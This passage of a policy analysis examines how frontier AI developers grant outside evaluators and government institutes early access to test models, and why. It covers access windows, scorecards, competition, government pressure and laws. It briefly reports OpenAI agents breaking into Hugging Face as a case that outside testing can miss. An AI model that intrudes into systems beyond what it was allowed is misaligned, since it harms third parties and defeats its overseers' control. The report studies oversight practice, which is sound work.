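The table omits the three to five weeks Google reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the public probably had access to the model before the tester did.

### Where the developers differ

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have given early access to all four testers. Both appear to have given access to METR's predecessor before any government institute existed. Google seems to have given access to a government first, while Meta is known to have given it only to outside evaluators. The best official confirmation of British access to a Google model is for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and selected customers already had that model.

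The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. OpenAI and Google each reported that the longest continuous access any outsider had to their latest model (GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) was between two and three weeks. This seems typical, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of AI companies, reports that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch.

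The index gives no testing window for Anthropic or Meta. The gap is odd in Anthropic's case, because the company has given more detail than most developers about what its testers could see. Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether those testers had time to use their access.

Developers differed in how much access they gave. OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had given outsiders versions of their models without safety filters or refusal training. Google switched off only the filters. Anthropic gave the UK institute an unreleased checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.7, which the institute could run with and without reasoning, and let it read the full reasoning traces. Every company that answered a question about usage limits capped testers' use, but at a higher level than ordinary customers'.

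No outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box testing on a closed model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). OpenAI's November agreement to let Goodfire study a model's internals during training may have changed that.

Developers also named different numbers of outside testers. OpenAI named five for GPT-5.5: the two government institutes, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular. Google named three companies for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic named only the UK institute for Opus 4.7. Meta named eight organisations for Muse Spark. Four of them worked on biological threats, the area where outside testing of that model had looked weakest, but they also helped Meta design its experiments and interpret the results, so they were partly consultants to the company they were checking.

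OpenAI said the outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. Meta said its outside tests ended before broad internal use, so Apollo almost certainly had access to Muse Spark before the public did. Meta's order looks safer after the breaches of summer 2026, all of which happened before or apart from any customer's use. The index's summary lists only OpenAI as disclosing the timing, although Meta's answer also gave it.

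Google had the strictest publication terms and reported only its own summaries of outsiders' findings. Anthropic let evaluators publish after a review and possible cuts. OpenAI's evaluators needed its approval only to publish results from tests done before release. OpenAI also said that the government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their findings private, so the developer is not always responsible when a report is missing.

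### What the scorecards measure

Seven experts graded the companies for the index. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) failed.

These grades are a poor guide to outside access, because testing by outsiders before release is only one of the six indicators they are based on. The others include the company's own tests and its rewards for people who report flaws, so three companies with quite different outside testing received the same grade. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint", which is fair for Opus 4.7 but not for the company's record as a whole. The evidence for the grades also ends on 3 June 2026, before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

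The index is more useful for two specific findings. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its GLM-5 model, one of the few cases where the public record clearly shows that a developer commissioned none. The index also found no developer that had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations for the model being compared. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close, but they covered earlier models.

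The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it, and that it is hard to tell a company that tests little from one that discloses little. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the nine companies in the index, so it has no data for their rows.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written safety policies. One policy scored 10% on whether outsiders repeat tests of the company's safeguards, because it mentioned external experts only as a supplement to the company's own team and did not describe their methods. These scores measure what companies promise, which can differ from what they do, as when Google gave the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

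### Whether rivals followed a leader

Anthropic has long argued that a developer can start a "race to the top", which Dario Amodei has described as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. On this view, when a company adopts a stricter safety practice, customers, employees and the public can judge its competitors by that standard, and the competitors then have to match it to protect their reputations.

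If this explains outside testing, the dates should show that one developer voluntarily gave access and announced it, and that its rivals offered similar access within months. They should also show that companies that benefit from a reputation for safety moved first, and that governments did not have to intervene.

A public promise to embed evaluators seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the practice itself. Amodei made that promise on 12 September 2026, Sam Altman soon promised the same, and OpenAI announced four agreements in November. METR had already carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems in March, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), six months before Altman's promise. The early assessments were short, involved few evaluators and covered a narrow range of activity.

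But OpenAI had another reason to act, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* uses that breach as its main example of what testing a finished model from outside can miss. OpenAI also gave its evaluators narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. One would expect this from a company concerned about its standing, since most people compare announcements rather than contracts.

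The order of the British tests in 2024 is also consistent with developers imitating one another, but it is weaker evidence of imitation than it first appears, because other pressures may also explain the timing. Google's tests came in February, Anthropic's in June and OpenAI's by December. In April, Politico had named the companies that were withholding access, so Anthropic faced public criticism as well as competition from Google. By December, OpenAI had also signed an agreement with the US institute, which then tested o1 jointly with the British one.

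The American agreements don't fit the argument well. The US institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day in August 2024, so neither company was visibly following the other. If reputation had been enough of a motive, Google should have joined soon afterwards, especially as it was already working with the British institute. Its agreement came 20 months later, on the same day as those of Microsoft and xAI.

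xAI is an especially awkward case, because it does not seem to compete on its reputation for safety. It had fallen from fourth place to seventh in the index by July 2026. Microsoft fits better. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", as Fox Business reported. A company's stated motive proves little, but Microsoft sells AI to businesses and governments that may ask who has tested it.

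Meta only partly fits this pattern. It gave Apollo and others early access to Muse Spark after its main American rivals had made such tests common, and it rose from sixth place to fourth in the index. But it was slow to give the US government access, even when *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) compared it directly with its competitors in June.

Competition can also reduce testing. The Financial Times' sources blamed it for OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it. Those promises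 were about pausing, not outside testing, so the evidence is indirect, but companies could copy each other's lax practices as well as their strict ones.

Rivalry also gives developers a reason to limit what testers can see. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access because they fear leaks of valuable intellectual property. Anthropic, for example, withheld its models' architecture from METR's team.

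### Whether governments pushed them

Government pressure explains the American agreements better. Two companies signed in August 2024 and three more in May 2026, and each group's agreements were announced on the same day. The obvious reason is that the companies were negotiating with the same institute. But the shared dates may make the agreements look more coordinated than they were, because the institute chose when to announce them and the companies may have agreed weeks apart.

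Summits had a weaker effect. The Bletchley summit produced a joint endorsement of government testing in November 2023, but the first known British tests of Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were spread over the following 13 months. The Seoul summit may have helped bring about Anthropic's test, which came a month later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI attended the same Bletchley session or endorsed its outcome, but none has a confirmed government test of its own model.

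Access also continued after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, when American pressure was probably at its lowest. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to o3 that April, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in May. By then the two companies had routines and working relationships with the testers, and they had good reasons to keep them, since the institutes found flaws in the companies' safeguards for free.

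The administration's attitude had changed by May 2026. Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report, called the new agreements an important change of tone for a government that had repeatedly warned against excessive regulation. It also reported that OpenAI had confirmed it gave the government GPT-5.5 before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* linked the agreements to the models' rapid progress at finding security flaws and to competition with China.

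News that the White House was considering mandatory reviews appeared the day before the three agreements. Contracts of this kind take longer than a day to negotiate, so the news itself cannot have caused them. But the companies may well have heard about the idea earlier, and voluntary agreements would have been a way to make mandatory reviews seem unnecessary.

The export controls of June 2026 are the clearest case of government pressure. At the end of that month, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access, and OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The pressure changed how much access the government got and when other customers received the models, but it does not explain why either company first gave testers access, because both had been giving the US institute early access since 2024.

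Direct requests for access had mixed results. OpenAI agreed to one in June, while Meta said it hoped to sign soon but then announced no agreement. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) connected the request to growing security concerns about AI. Officials were much more worried about models as capable as Mythos than about Meta's Muse Spark, so Meta risked less by delaying. In September, by contrast, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

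There is little evidence that developers granted access to win government contracts, and no public evidence that any contract depended on it. According to the index, the leading American developers dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence work, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the US government. But Anthropic lost a contract early in 2026 after refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, and it still let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch in June. Meta was also seeking defence partnerships but did not sign with the US institute.

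Government pressure also doesn't explain most of the access that METR and Apollo have had. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to METR's predecessor before the White House commitments of July 2023 and before either government institute existed. No government is known to have asked Anthropic to publish Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Developers had their own reasons for using these evaluators, including the need for skills their staff lacked and for the credibility of an outside opinion.

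### What the laws require

None of the laws below existed when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first let outsiders test their models, so law cannot explain how the practice began. It could explain later changes. The laws differ in what they require.

| Law | Access before release | Disclosure of outside tests | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, for those who sign it, with exceptions | To EU officials | No |
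| EU powers since August 2026 | Only if officials demand it | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, to the public | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No | Yes, to the public | Yes, every year from 2028 |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring early access. The Decoder reported that an early draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators. The final version requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess the most capable models for serious risks, as part of the risk assessment that developers complete before putting a model on the European market.

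A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter because few organisations can do these evaluations.

According to the Future of Life Institute, under the code, evaluators should receive access to reasoning traces, the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with information about training data and earlier test results. Developers must also provide enough time, computing power and staff support. They need permission to store or analyse what testers send and receive. Google told the institute that it keeps no such records. OpenAI offers the same protection on request, but said this is not always technically possible before a release.

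Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and a developer can choose another way to comply. The code does not require a company that hasn't signed it to admit an outside evaluator, although the Act still applies to that company.

The code's benchmark of 20 working days does not appear to have set the length of outside tests. METR had GPT-5 for exactly 20 working days, but its access began on 10 July 2025, the day the European Commission released the code, so OpenAI must have planned it earlier. The drafts may have influenced OpenAI, but later windows were shorter. METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and no outsider had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

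*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that frontier companies could already provide the middle of its three levels of access. By that standard, companies could practically give more access than they do now. The highest level would go beyond the code and would probably take more than 20 working days, because white-box methods are still experimental.

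The EU's own powers are newer. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, order a recall and demand access to a model, even from an unwilling developer. These powers do not oblige developers to submit every model before release, and none of the tests in the first table is known to have resulted from them.

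California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, including a summary of how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 contain the same requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It also warns that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

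SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which partly fits the timing of developers' disclosures about outside testing. xAI's document for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, did not specify any outside testing before release, while Meta named its testers for Muse Spark in April 2026. But Google had named outside testers for Gemini 3 before the law applied, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so for years. Meta's full report also came out 20 days after Muse Spark's launch. If the law covered that model, Meta would have needed to disclose its outside testing earlier to comply. The law has probably made it harder for developers not to say whether outsiders tested their models, but it probably hasn't led to many more tests.

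Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly audits from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework and must receive unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could meet these requirements without testing any model before release, unless the company's framework promises such tests. The audits have not begun, so they cannot have caused any of the access granted so far.

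The prospect of legislation fits the timing of the agreements better than enacted laws do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in the week that California's legislature passed SB-1047, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed while the White House was considering mandatory reviews. In 2025, Hersey interpreted the companies' voluntary testing as an attempt to avoid strict rules. This explanation also fits the agreements' voluntary form, which lets companies show cooperation while keeping control over the terms. It does not explain why Meta, which faced the same prospect of mandatory reviews in May 2026, still had no published agreement seven months later.
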